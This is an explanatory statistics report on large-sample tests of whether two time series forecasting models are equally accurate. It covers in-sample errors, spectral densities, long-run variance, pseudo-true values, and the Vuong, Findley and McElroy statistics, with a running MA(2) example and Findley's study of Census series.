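# Testing whether two forecasting models are equally accurate, using in-sample forecast errors

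## Forecast errors, time series models and large-sample tests

A test of equal forecast accuracy compares two forecasting models on the same series of data. The model with the smaller average squared forecast error looks more accurate, and the test helps an analyst judge whether that advantage reflects a lasting difference between the models or only chance in the period studied. This matters to statistical agencies. The US Census Bureau's X-12-ARIMA program, for instance, extends a series with a year or more of forecasts before it filters out the seasonal pattern, so the forecasting model has some influence on the adjusted figures.

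Suppose an analyst fits two models to 100 monthly observations, and their average squared errors are 1.10 and 1.25. The first model's error is lower by 0.15, but the second model might have the lower error in another 100 months from the same source. Whether 0.15 is a large difference depends on how much the difference would vary between such samples, and most of the difficulty in this subject is in estimating that variation.

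### Series, autocovariances and models

Wₜ is the value of a series in period t. The theory starts with a stationary series, whose mean, variance and correlations between values a given number of periods apart do not change over time. We assume a mean of zero to keep the formulas short. The autocovariance at lag k, γ(k), is then the expected product of two values k periods apart, and γ(0) is the variance. Dividing γ(k) by γ(0) gives the autocorrelation, which lies between −1 and 1.

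The simplest stationary series is white noise, written εₜ, which has mean zero, constant variance σ², and no correlation between different periods. Its past values therefore don't improve a linear forecast of its future values. The other models are built from white noise.

A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), makes each value a fraction of the previous one plus a new shock:

Wₜ = φWₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with φ between −1 and 1.

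The autocovariances of an AR(1) process are γ(k) = σ²φᵏ/(1 − φ²). With φ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, they are 1.333, 0.667 and 0.333 at lags 0, 1 and 2, and they keep halving at each lag without reaching zero. An AR(p) model uses the last p values.

A moving average model, MA(q), builds each value from the current shock and the last q shocks. Take this MA(2) series, with shocks of variance 1:

Wₜ = εₜ + ⅓εₜ₋₁ + ½εₜ₋₂.

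The variance is 1 + 1/9 + 1/4 = 1.361. Values one period apart share two shocks, so γ(1) = 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. Values two periods apart share one shock, and γ(2) is also 0.5. Values further apart share no shocks, so their autocovariances are zero.

γ(1) and γ(2) are equal by design. McElroy and Findley (2010) used this series in *Selection Between Models Through Multi-Step-Ahead Forecasting* to check how well several tests behave, and it is the running example here. They fitted two incorrect models to it, an AR(1) and an AR(2) with its first coefficient fixed at zero. The second model, Wₜ = φ₂Wₜ₋₂ + εₜ, forecasts only from the value two periods back. The models are nonnested because neither is a restricted version of the other.

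ARMA(p,q) models combine p autoregressive terms with q moving average terms. Many real series wander too much to be stationary, and the usual remedy is differencing, which replaces the levels with their period-to-period changes. For example, the levels 100, 102, 101, 105 become 2, −1, 4. Differencing a random walk once gives white noise, because each step of the walk is a new shock. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model is an ARMA(p,q) model for a series that has been differenced d times. McElroy and Findley's data include 197 concentration readings from a chemical process, for which a standard textbook recommends an ARIMA(0,1,1), which is an MA(1) fitted to the series after differencing it once.

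### Forecast errors

Suppose the latest value of a series is 2, the one before it is −1, and both models in the running example have a coefficient of 0.5. The AR(1) forecasts 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the next period, and the gapped AR(2) forecasts 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. If the next value is 0.6, the one-step errors are −0.4 and 1.1, and their squares are 0.16 and 1.21. The loss difference for that period, model 1's squared error minus model 2's, is −1.05. Averaging these differences over the sample gives the gap between the two models' average squared errors.

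The forecast horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead being forecast. Two periods ahead, the AR(1) applies its coefficient twice and forecasts 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. If the AR(1) is the correct model, with shocks of variance 1, its two-step error is εₜ₊₂ + 0.5εₜ₊₁, which has variance 1.25, compared with 1 for the one-step error. Consecutive two-step errors share a shock, so they are correlated even though the model is correct. In general, the h-step errors of a correct model form a moving average of order at most h − 1, so errors h or more periods apart are uncorrelated. This need not hold for a wrong model, and McElroy and Findley point out that even its one-step errors need not be white noise.

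An in-sample forecast error is the error for an observation that was also used to fit the model. The forecast may use only earlier values of the series, as above, but the coefficient 0.5 was estimated from the whole sample, including the value being forecast. Out-of-sample errors come from observations held back from the fitting. Many textbooks recommend only out-of-sample errors. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from a forecasting textbook, warns that the size of in-sample errors is not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors. A later section covers this objection. McElroy and Findley's tests, like most of those covered here, use in-sample errors.

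### The spectral density and the periodogram

Several of the later formulas are integrals over frequency. The spectral density f(λ) of a series divides its variance among cycles of different speeds. The frequency λ runs from −π to π, in radians per period. Values near zero stand for slow swings, π/6 for a twelve-period cycle, and π for a series that flips up and down every period. The spectral density is a sum of autocovariances weighted by cosines,

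f(λ) = γ(0) + 2γ(1) cos λ + 2γ(2) cos 2λ + …,

and the autocovariances come back from it by integration:

γ(k) = (1/2π) ∫ f(λ) cos(kλ) dλ, over λ from −π to π.

Each determines the other. The position of the 2π is a convention. All formulas below follow McElroy and Findley and QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Covariance Stationary Processes*, which put it in the second formula. Putting it elsewhere, as Kedem (2021) does in *TS Mean Estimation*, makes the spectral density smaller by a factor of 2π.

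The spectral density of white noise is σ² at every frequency. For the AR(1) with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the density falls from 4 at frequency zero to 0.44 at π, because positive correlation between neighbouring values makes the series swing slowly.

The spectral density is convenient here because of what filtering does to it. A filter turns one series into another by taking a weighted sum of present and past values. The AR(1)'s one-step error, Wₜ − 0.5Wₜ₋₁, is the output of a filter with weights 1 and −0.5. Filtering multiplies the spectral density, frequency by frequency, by the squared magnitude of the filter, which in this case is

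g(λ) = |1 − 0.5e^(−iλ)|² = 1.25 − cos λ.

This g is the error filter function of the model. It equals 0.25 at frequency zero and 2.25 at π. If the data come from the AR(1), multiplying their spectrum by g gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 at zero, 0.44 × 2.25 = 1 at π, and 1 at every frequency between, so the errors are white noise, as they should be. For the MA(2) series, the product is 0.84 at zero and 3.06 at π, so the errors contain a pattern that the model has missed.

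Since the variance of any series is its γ(0), the mean squared forecast error is

(1/2π) ∫ g(λ) f(λ) dλ.

For the MA(2) series and a coefficient of 0.5, the integral is 1.20. No forecast of that series from its own past can have a mean squared error below 1, the variance of the shocks. At longer horizons, only the error filter function g changes. For the same AR(1) model, the two-step error is Wₜ − 0.25Wₜ₋₂, so g is 1.0625 − 0.5 cos 2λ.

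In practice f is unknown. The periodogram I(λ) is its raw estimate from n observations:

I(λ) = (1/n) |Σ Wₜe^(−itλ)|².

Apart from how the mean is treated, the periodogram I(λ) is the cosine sum above with sample autocovariances in place of the true ones. It is a poor estimate at any single frequency. In QuantEcon's *Estimation of Spectra*, a simulated periodogram is very jagged with 40 observations and not much better with 1,200. Averages of the periodogram over frequency are much more reliable because the irregularities largely cancel. McElroy and Findley therefore measure a model's performance by (1/2π) ∫ g(λ) I(λ) dλ. With fixed coefficients, this differs negligibly from the ordinary average of squared errors in large samples.

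### Test statistics, size and power

A test begins with a null hypothesis, which here is that the two models forecast equally well, in a sense the next section defines exactly. The analyst then computes a test statistic, a number whose behaviour under the null hypothesis is known. This report uses a t-ratio, which is the average loss difference divided by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much that average would vary from sample to sample.

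The exact distribution of such a ratio usually cannot be derived, so large-sample tests use its limiting distribution, which it approaches as n grows. Under the null hypothesis, and with a suitable standard error, the limiting distribution is standard normal, with 5% of its probability beyond ±1.96. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio falls outside those bounds.

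In the running example, both models have the same long-run mean squared one-step error. McElroy and Findley calculate that the average loss difference, multiplied by √n, has a limiting standard deviation of 1.239, so with 100 observations the standard error is about 0.124. If the gap of 0.15 from the opening had come from these two models, the t-ratio would be −1.21. A t-ratio at least that large, in either direction, occurs by chance about 23% of the time.

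The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. Power grows with the true gap and the sample size. If the true gap were 0.3 and the standard deviation still about 1.24, a two-sided 5% test would detect the gap about 40% of the time with 50 observations, 68% with 100 and 93% with 200.

All of this depends on the denominator of the t-ratio. For the same pair of models, a widely used standard error corresponds to a limiting standard deviation of 1.020, when the correct figure is 1.239. The numerator's true mean is still zero, but every t-ratio is 1.215 times too large. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects whenever the correct ratio exceeds 1.96/1.215 = 1.61 in absolute value, which happens nearly 11% of the time in large samples. More data does not help, because the error is in the limit itself. The test will also reject false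 hypotheses more often, but McElroy and Findley advise disregarding any gain in power that comes from a poor approximation to the variance.

A standard error that avoids this problem in large samples uses a consistent estimate of the variance, which converges to the true variance as the sample grows.

### The long-run variance

The figure of 1.020 is too small because it leaves out the correlation between loss differences in different periods. The same thing happens with the mean of any correlated series. For n independent observations, the variance of the mean is γ(0)/n. With correlation, every pair of observations contributes a covariance. There are n − k pairs at lag k, so

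n × Var(mean) = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

As n grows, the weights 1 − k/n tend to one and the right-hand side tends to γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + …, the sum of the autocovariances at all lags, positive and negative. This sum is the long-run variance. Mikusheva (2007) calls it the "correct scale measure" for the central limit theorem with correlated data in *Limit Theorems, OLS, and HAC*. The cosine formula at λ = 0 gives the same sum, so the long-run variance is also the spectral density at frequency zero.

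LibreTexts' *Estimation of the Mean* derives the sum for an AR(1) as σ²/(1 − φ)². With φ = 0.5 and σ² = 1 it equals 4, three times the ordinary variance of 1.333. The exact figure at n = 100 is 3.95, close to this limit. The standard error of the mean of 100 observations is then about 0.20, whereas the formula for independent data gives 0.115. An analyst who uses 0.115 to test whether the mean is zero, at a nominal 5% level, will reject a true hypothesis about 26% of the time. With negative correlation, high and low values offset each other, so the mean varies less than the formula for independent data implies.

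| φ | Ordinary variance | Long-run variance | Rejections by a nominal 5% test that ignores correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.07% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 100 | 65% |

The theory requires correlation to die out fast enough for the sum to be finite. Mikusheva illustrates what goes wrong otherwise with a series that repeats one randomly drawn value forever. The series is stationary, but its average does not converge to the true mean.

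Adding up every available sample autocovariance does not give a consistent estimate of the long-run variance. Mikusheva shows that, for a series with known mean zero, this sum equals n times the square of the sample mean, which stays random however large n becomes. The sum includes too many poorly estimated terms, the last of which uses only one pair of observations. One remedy is to leave out the longer lags. LibreTexts stops at lag √n, which is lag 10 for 100 observations. Stopping early omits some real correlation and can make the total negative. With one lag and equal weights, this happens whenever the first sample autocorrelation is below −0.5. Suitable weights that shrink as the lag grows prevent a negative total.

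## What it means for two models to forecast equally well

An AR(1) fitted to 100 observations usually has a slightly different coefficient from one fitted to 200 observations of the same series, so its forecasts are slightly different too. A hypothesis about how well "the AR(1)" forecasts must therefore refer to one particular coefficient. The theory uses the value to which the estimates converge as the sample grows. If the model is correct, this limit is the true parameter. An incorrect model has no true parameter, so statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true value.

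### The pseudo-true value

Each set of parameter values θ gives a model a spectral density, f_θ. The Kullback–Leibler discrepancy measures how far f_θ is from the true spectral density f:

D(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ ( log f_θ(λ) + f(λ)/f_θ(λ) ) dλ.

At each frequency, the expression in brackets is smallest when f_θ equals f. Only a correct model can match f at every frequency. For an incorrect model, the pseudo-true value is the θ that minimises D. Fitting minimises D with the periodogram in place of f. McElroy and Findley assume that D has only one minimiser. Under that assumption, both the fitted estimates and ordinary maximum likelihood estimates converge to it.

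The pseudo-true value also minimises the mean squared one-step forecast error. McElroy (2016), in *Nonnested model comparisons for time series*, obtains this result by first minimising D over the shock variance σ². The argument requires σ² to be a parameter that can vary independently of the coefficients.

A model's one-step error filter turns a series with spectral density f_θ into white noise with variance σ², so g × f_θ = σ², and therefore f_θ = σ²/g. Putting this into D gives

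D = log σ² − (1/2π) ∫ log g dλ + (1/σ²) × (1/2π) ∫ g f dλ.

The middle term is zero, because an error filter gives the current value a weight of one, and for the invertible models considered here log g then averages to zero over frequency. With a coefficient of 0.5 in the AR(1), for example, log g rises from −1.39 at frequency zero to 0.81 at π, and the negative and positive parts cancel. The last integral is the mean squared one-step error, J. This leaves

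D = log σ² + J/σ².

For given coefficients, the value of σ² that minimises D is J, and D then equals log J + 1. The coefficients then affect D only through J, so the same coefficients minimise both.

In the running example, the AR(1)'s one-step error is Wₜ − φWₜ₋₁. With ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2, its mean square is

J(φ) = γ(0)(1 + φ²) − 2φγ(1) = γ(0)(1 − ρ₁²) + γ(0)(φ − ρ₁)².

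The mean squared error is smallest at φ = ρ₁, where it equals γ(0)(1 − ρ₁²). The same calculation for the gapped AR(2) gives a pseudo-true coefficient of ρ₂ and a mean squared error of γ(0)(1 − ρ₂²). The two errors are equal when ρ₁ and ρ₂ have the same magnitude.

For the MA(2) series, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both (1/2)/(49/36) = 18/49, or about 0.367, and both models have a mean squared error of

(49/36) × (1 − (18/49)²) ≈ 1.177,

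in units of the shock variance.

### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the two models, each at its pseudo-true value, have the same mean squared forecast error at the chosen horizon h. If g₁ and g₂ are their h-step error filter functions at those values, this means

(1/2π) ∫ g₁ f dλ = (1/2π) ∫ g₂ f dλ.

McElroy calls this forecast equivalence. For one-step forecasts, it agrees with the older hypothesis that two models are equally close to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler discrepancy. Vuong developed tests of that hypothesis for independent data in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989). The smallest value of the discrepancy D is log J + 1, so two models have equal discrepancies exactly when they have equal one-step errors.

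Much of the forecasting literature starts from forecasts instead of models. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes an R package for comparing forecasts, takes two series of forecasts and a loss function, and states the null hypothesis as a mean loss difference of zero. The best-known test of that hypothesis is the Diebold–Mariano test, which was meant for comparing forecasts and not models, according to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. A hypothesis about models has to specify which parameter values produce the forecasts. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* notes that West (1996) used the limits of the parameter estimates in his out-of-sample test for nonnested regressions.

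Two models can forecast equally well even though their average squared errors in a sample differ, as they almost always do. In the running example, the null hypothesis is true, but the averages differ by more than 0.12 in about a third of samples of 100 observations. Equal averages in one sample would not prove the null hypothesis, because chance can offset a real difference.

Two forecast-equivalent models can make different errors in individual periods, as long as the mean squares of those errors are equal. McElroy calls a stronger condition model equivalence, which means that the two models have the same spectral density at their pseudo-true values and therefore make identical forecasts. The models in the running example are forecast equivalent but not model equivalent. If the latest value is 2 and the one before it is −1, the AR(1) forecasts 0.73 and the gapped AR(2) forecasts −0.37.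 The mean squared difference between their forecasts is 0.23.

Two models can be model equivalent without being correct, because both can converge to the same incorrect model. Suppose an analyst fits an AR(1) and an AR(2) to an MA(2) series with coefficients 0.598 and 0.5. The first two autocorrelations of this series are 0.558 and 0.311. Because 0.311 is the square of 0.558, the AR(2)'s second coefficient converges to zero, and both models converge to an AR(1) with coefficient 0.558. Their mean squared error is 1.107, while the correct MA(2) has a mean squared error of 1.

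### Nested, nonnested and overlapping models

In these definitions, a model is a family of spectral densities, one for each permitted set of parameter values. One model is nested in another if every member of its family also belongs to the other's. For example, an MA(1) is nested in an MA(2) because setting the last coefficient to zero turns the MA(2) into an MA(1). An autoregression and a moving average are nonnested, and so are two autoregressions with gaps if each uses a lag that the other leaves out (Findley, 1990, *Making Difficult Model Comparisons*).

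Nonnested models overlap if they have some members in common. The AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) overlap, because both become white noise when their coefficients are zero. White noise is the only member they share, so they are model equivalent only if ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both zero. (McElroy uses "overlapping" in a narrower sense, for two models that both contain the true process.)

Model equivalence is a much narrower condition than forecast equivalence. McElroy shows this for all invertible MA(2) series, with coefficients τ₁ and τ₂ in place of 1/3 and 1/2. The AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) are forecast equivalent when

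τ₁ = ±τ₂/(1 + τ₂),

and setting τ₂ = 1/2 gives the τ₁ = 1/3 of the running example. On a graph of τ₁ against τ₂, these solutions form two curves, which cross at the origin. Model equivalence holds only at the origin. There, the loss difference at the pseudo-true values is zero in every period, so the variance in the denominator of the t-ratio is zero and the ratio no longer has a standard normal limit.

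### Findley's two propositions

Findley proved that if a model forecasts one step ahead as well as the true model does, it is the true model. The proof compares the model's error, eₜ, with the error of the best linear forecast from the past, εₜ, which has variance σ².

1. Each error is Wₜ minus a forecast, so Wₜ cancels in the difference eₜ − εₜ. What remains is the best forecast minus the model's forecast, which depends only on past values.
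2. The error εₜ is uncorrelated with every past value. Otherwise, those past values could improve the best forecast.
3. It follows that εₜ is uncorrelated with eₜ − εₜ. When eₜ = εₜ + (eₜ − εₜ) is squared and averaged, the cross term is zero, and E(eₜ²) = σ² + E((eₜ − εₜ)²).
4. If the model's mean squared error is also σ², the last term is zero. The two forecasts then always agree, so the model's filter is the true one.

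In the running example, the last term in step 3 is 0.177 for each model. In this result, "true" refers only to the autocorrelations. A model with the right filter may still have the wrong distribution for the shocks, and a nonlinear forecast might be more accurate.

Findley's other proposition is that two nested models that forecast equally well are model equivalent if the larger model has a unique pseudo-true value. Findley calls this "obvious but fundamental" and gives no proof, but the argument is short. The smaller model's best member also belongs to the larger model. If it has the same mean squared error as the larger model's best member, it is also a best member of the larger model. The larger model has only one best member by assumption, so the two models have the same best member.

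McElroy notes that the pseudo-true coefficients of an autoregression are always unique, because they solve a system of linear equations with a single solution. A moving average can have more than one set. For example, when an MA(1) is fitted to the series Wₜ = −0.9Wₜ₋₂ + εₜ, whose autocorrelations at odd lags are all zero, coefficients of 0.78 and −0.78 both give the minimum mean squared error, 3.93 times the shock variance. An MA(1) that allows only positive coefficients therefore has the same minimum error as the unrestricted MA(1), but the unrestricted estimate may be close to −0.78.

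When the larger of two nested models only adds coefficients to the smaller one, the proposition implies that the two forecast equally well if and only if those extra coefficients are zero. Clark and McCracken (2012) report in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* that most earlier work on nested forecasts tested whether they are zero. They instead test for equal accuracy in a finite sample.

Together, the two propositions imply that if distinct models forecast equally well one step ahead, both are incorrect. They are also nonnested, provided that the pseudo-true values are unique. If one of the models were correct, its pseudo-true value would be the true parameter, and its mean squared error would be σ². By the first proposition, a second model with the same error would also be correct, and the two would be the same model at their pseudo-true values.

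When the null hypothesis holds and the models are distinct, neither model's one-step errors are white noise, so we cannot simplify the variance of the test statistic by assuming that they are.

### Other horizons and other losses

The null hypothesis can be true at one horizon and false at another. For the MA(2) series of the running example, the mean squared errors at the one-step pseudo-true values are as follows.

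| Horizon | AR(1) | Gapped AR(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.177 | 1.177 |
| 2 | 1.251 | 1.177 |
| 3 | 1.364 | 1.386 |

The models are equally accurate at one step, the gapped AR(2) is more accurate at two, and the AR(1) is more accurate at three. At three steps, both are slightly less accurate than forecasting zero in every period, which has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the series, 1.361.

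The models differ at two steps because the usual fitting procedure minimises the one-step error. The AR(1) forecasts two steps ahead by squaring its coefficient, which gives 0.135Wₜ. The gapped AR(2) forecasts ρ₂Wₜ, or 0.367Wₜ, which is the best linear forecast from Wₜ alone. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.606 would make the same two-step forecast, but its one-step error would rise to 1.255. In general, the AR(1)'s two-step error exceeds the gapped AR(2)'s by γ(0)(ρ₂ − ρ₁²)², so the two-step errors are equal only if ρ₂ = ρ₁². For the errors to be equal at both one and two steps, both autocorrelations would have to be zero.

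An analyst who cares about several horizons can test each separately, as Findley recommended. Findley (1991), in *Convergence of Finite Multistep Predictors from Incorrect Models*, derived a statistic for any chosen horizon. McElroy and Findley also suggest combining the horizons by replacing each g with a weighted sum of the error filter functions. With equal weights on the first three horizons, the gapped AR(2)'s average error is smaller by 0.017.

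More than one step ahead, an incorrect model can forecast as accurately as the correct one. Suppose the series is an AR(1) with φ = 0.5. The gapped AR(2) is then incorrect, and its coefficient converges to ρ₂ = 0.25. Its two-step forecast, 0.25Wₜ, is the same as the correct model's, so both have a mean squared error of 1.25. At one step, the correct model's mean squared error is 1, while the gapped model's is still 1.25. The conclusion that both models must be incorrect therefore applies only to one-step forecasts.

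Whether two models forecast equally well also depends on the choice of loss. If the shocks in the running example are normally distributed, both models' errors are normal with mean zero and the same variance, so their mean absolute errors are also equal, at 0.866.

Now suppose the shock is zero in 99% of periods and is otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability. The shocks still have variance 1 and the autocovariances do not change, so both mean squared errors remain 1.177, but the mean absolute error is 0.159 for the AR(1) and 0.176 for the gapped AR(2). Each nonzero shock affects the AR(1)'s errors in four periods and the gapped AR(2)'s in five. The squared effects have the same sum for both models, but the absolute effects sum to about 11% more for the gapped AR(2). An analyst who wants to minimise absolute error should therefore prefer the AR(1), even though the null hypothesis of equal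 mean squared error is exactly true.

### Whether exact equality is only a coincidence

There is no particular reason for two incorrect models to have exactly the same mean squared error. In the graph of MA(2) coefficients, the ties lie on two curves, so a point chosen at random from the whole region would almost certainly miss them. McElroy and Findley needed an exact tie to check the size of their tests, and the only suitable pairs they knew of were autoregressions with gaps. A critic can reasonably ask why anyone would test the hypothesis of equal accuracy when it is almost certainly false.

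Near-ties occur in practice. McElroy compared two models of sales at US electronics and appliance stores from 1992 to 2007. One was a seasonal model with four coefficients, and the other was a moving average of order 13 with all but the last coefficient fixed at zero. The logarithm of the estimated one-step error variance was −7.65 for both, and the test statistic was −0.017. An exact tie is still implausible, but the test can be justified without one.

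In practice, a two-sided test is used to decide whether the data favour model 1, favour model 2, or do not settle which is better. Vuong described his tests as directional for this reason. Findley's 1991 paper makes the similar point that when the two errors differ, its statistic grows in proportion to √n times the difference, and the statistic's sign identifies the better model.

Exact equality is the borderline case that sets the error rate. When the models are equally accurate, a 5% test favours each one 2.5% of the time in large samples. If model 1 is even slightly better, the chance of wrongly favouring model 2 is below 2.5%. Suppose the true gap is 0.01 and the limiting standard deviation is 1.24, as in the running example. With 100 observations, the test favours the better model about 3.0% of the time and the worse one about 2.1%. It favours neither in the remaining 95% of samples,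 which is reasonable when the data contain so little information about which model is better. Detecting a gap that small 80% of the time would take about 120,000 observations.

Kunst, in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, has a more basic objection. He argues that applying these tests is "conceptually mistaken", and that low power is not the main problem. The objection has force when an analyst only has to choose between two models. If the models cost the same to use and there is no other reason to prefer one, the analyst can take the one with the smaller average error, whether or not the difference is significant. A test is more useful when someone wants to claim that one model forecasts better, or needs evidence before replacing a model already in use.

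Failing to reject the null hypothesis that two models are equally accurate is not evidence that they are. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with a naive forecast, which uses today's closing value of the S&P 500 stock index as the forecast for tomorrow. Across 966 trading days, the naive forecast had the smaller average squared error in both comparisons, but the test statistics were only 1.35 and 1.15. The paper concludes that the data could not show a meaningful difference, not that the networks were as accurate as the naive forecast.

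## The test statistic and its limiting distribution

Vuong's test for independent data compares the likelihoods of two fitted models. A model's likelihood is the probability density of the observed data under that model, and maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that maximize it. For Gaussian time series models, comparing likelihoods means comparing in-sample forecast errors.

### Vuong's statistic for independent data

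With n independent observations, the log-likelihood is a sum of one term per observation, and so is the difference between two models' log-likelihoods:

L = Σ mₜ, where mₜ = log p₁(yₜ) − log p₂(yₜ).

The densities p₁ and p₂ come from the two fitted models, and a positive L favours model 1.

As the sample grows, L/n converges to μ, the expected value of mₜ at the pseudo-true values. This limit is the amount by which model 1 is closer to the truth than model 2, measured by the Kullback–Leibler discrepancy. If μ is not zero, L behaves like μn and diverges to plus or minus infinity, so its sign eventually identifies the closer model.

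If the models are distinct but equally close to the truth, μ is zero and the size of L typically grows only in proportion to √n. By the central limit theorem, L/√n has a normal limit with mean zero and variance ω², the variance of a single mₜ. In *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, Vuong estimated ω² by the sample variance of the n values of mₜ. This estimate is consistent, so L/(ω̂√n) is approximately standard normal in large samples when the models tie.

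Estimating the parameters in p₁ and p₂ does not affect the limit. A log-likelihood is flat at its maximum, so a small move away lowers it by an amount proportional to n times the square of the move. The estimates are typically about 1/√n away from their pseudo-true values, so the effect on L is on the order of n × (1/√n)², which does not grow with n and vanishes after dividing by √n. If the two models are the same at their pseudo-true values, however, L consists only of this effect and has a different distribution. Vuong proposed a preliminary test for that case.

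Suppose the values of mₜ for 200 observations have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Then L is 10, so the data are about 22,000 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2. Yet the test statistic is only 10/(0.6 × √200) = 1.18, well below 1.96. For a nested pair in which the smaller model is correct and the larger one adds a single coefficient, a log-likelihood difference of 10 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 samples. The same difference is weaker evidence for nonnested models because, when two distinct ones tie, it fluctuates more widely as n grows, whereas it stays bounded for nested models when the smaller one is correct.

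The same fluctuation affects Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a common way to choose between models. The difference in AIC between two models is twice the difference in their log-likelihoods, adjusted by two for each additional parameter. Findley points out that when two distinct models tie, the variance of this difference in AIC grows in proportion to n. In large samples, random variation can therefore easily outweigh the adjustment for parameters.

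### From likelihoods to forecast errors

Observations in a time series are not independent, but the log-likelihood is still a sum if each term is the log density of one observation given the earlier ones. For a Gaussian model, that density depends on the observation only through its one-step forecast error eₜ. Apart from a start-up effect that is negligible in large samples, the log-likelihood is

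−½ Σ ( log 2πσ² + eₜ²/σ² ).

As with the discrepancy D, the best σ² for given errors is their average square, σ̂², so the maximised log-likelihood is −(n/2)(log 2πσ̂² + 1). The constants cancel when one model's log-likelihood is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

−2L/n = log σ̂₁² − log σ̂₂².

The right-hand side compares the two models' average squared errors over the observations used to fit them. McElroy uses it as the likelihood ratio statistic for nonnested models. An analyst can compute it from the maximised log-likelihoods that fitting software normally reports. Its sign is opposite to L's, so a negative value favours model 1, as a negative loss difference does.

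In the opening example, the average squared errors over 100 observations were 1.10 and 1.25. The difference of their logs is −0.128 and L is 6.4, a likelihood ratio of about 600 to 1, but the t-ratio for the same gap was only −1.21.

Vuong's variance estimate does not carry over to time series. When distinct models tie at one step, neither model's errors are white noise, so the terms mₜ are generally correlated over time. The variance of L/√n is then their long-run variance, which the sample variance of mₜ does not estimate. Findley proved that 2L/√n has a normal limit under the null hypothesis. Its variance is the long-run variance of

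e₁ₜ²/σ₁² − e₂ₜ²/σ₂²,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two mean squared errors. Findley proposed several estimates of this variance but could not prove that they were consistent.

### Findley's plot and forty economic series

Because L diverges linearly when one model is better, Findley suggested plotting it against sample size. The analyst computes L for the first M observations, with M running from half the sample to all of it, and looks for a persistent slope in the later part of the graph. The expected slope is ½ log(σ₂²/σ₁²) per observation. In McElroy and Findley's example, an AR(1) fitted to an MA(2) series has a mean squared error 1.205 times that of the correct model. L should therefore move by about 0.093 per observation in favour of the correct model, or 9.3 over 100 observations.

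Refitting both models at every M is slow. Findley showed that for a broad class of models, the analyst can instead fit each model once to the full sample and add up the likelihood terms from that fit. In large samples, both versions of the plot have the same slope. They also looked very similar for the eight economic series that Findley plotted both ways.

It is easy to read too much into such a plot without a standard error. When the models are equally accurate, L is a sum of terms with mean zero, so it wanders much like a random walk. In the running example, its standard deviation after n observations is about 0.53√n, which is 5.3 after 100 observations and 10.5 after 400. A climb of five over 100 observations might look like a trend, but it would be unremarkable for these two models.

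Findley applied the plot and the test to 40 seasonal economic series from the Census Bureau, continuing earlier work by Bell and Pugh that had used AIC. For each series, Findley compared an individually chosen ARIMA model with a structural model, which adds together separate trend, seasonal and irregular components. Findley counted a plot as decisive only if its later part moved towards plus or minus infinity at a linear rate or faster, and did so for longer than any earlier movement in the opposite direction.

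| Group | ARIMA favoured | Structural favoured | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 series that fit the theory well | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 other series | 10 | 2 | 18 |

The ARIMA model was better in 17 of the 19 decisive plots, but more than half of the plots were inconclusive. The evidence from the second group is also weaker, because Findley had to overdifference one model so that both had the same differencing, and the theory behind the test does not cover that case.

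One of the two results in favour of a structural model depended on the sample period and the variance estimate. For shipments of fats and oils, the test statistic was −4.39, which strongly favoured the structural model. But the first six years of the series behaved differently from the rest, and when Findley dropped them, the statistic shrank to −0.47 and the plot became inconclusive. The −4.39 also came from a variance estimate designed to resist outliers. With an ordinary estimate, a few extreme values inflated the denominator, and the statistic for the full series was only −0.23.

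In the first group, the plot and a one-sided test at the 5% level agreed for all ten series. In about a third of the second group, only one of the two was decisive, often because the plot levelled off or reversed in the final years. After Findley removed an early change of regime from the series for household appliance shipments, the statistic was 4.71 in favour of the ARIMA model, but the plot rose for the first two thirds of its length and then went flat. Findley still considered it reasonable to use the ARIMA model for short-term forecasts, since the plot had never turned in favour of the structural model.

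Findley found the plots more informative than the test statistics and used the statistics to confirm or question them. The plots also rank several models consistently. Log-likelihood differences add up, so if model 1 gains steadily on model 2, and model 2 on model 3, then model 1 gains on model 3 at the sum of the two rates. The test statistics have different denominators for different pairs, and Findley could establish the same consistency for them only in large samples.

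### The average squared error at any horizon

The likelihood depends only on one-step errors, so it cannot directly compare forecasts made several periods ahead. In 1991, Findley therefore replaced the log-likelihood difference with the difference in average squared h-step errors. McElroy and Findley later developed a version based on the periodogram.

Let η₀, η₁, η₂ and so on be the weights of a model's h-step error filter, with η₀ = 1. The error for period t is

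eₜ = Wₜ + η₁Wₜ₋₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁W₁,

which treats the values before the start of the sample as zero. Instead of averaging eₜ² over the sample, McElroy and Findley use the periodogram integral introduced earlier,

Q = (1/2π) ∫ g(λ) I(λ) dλ

because statisticians already had limit theorems for integrals of this kind, including ones that apply when g depends on estimated parameters.

No numerical integration is necessary. Let γₖ(g) be the coefficient obtained by putting g in place of f in the formula for the autocovariance at lag k. Then

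Q = (1/n) Σₛ Σₜ γₛ₋ₜ(g) Wₛ Wₜ,

with both sums running from 1 to n. In matrix notation, this is W′Γ(g)W/n, where W is the column of observations and Γ(g) is the matrix of coefficients. For an ARMA or ARIMA model, g has the same form as the spectral density of some ARMA series, so standard routines for ARMA autocovariances can compute the coefficients.

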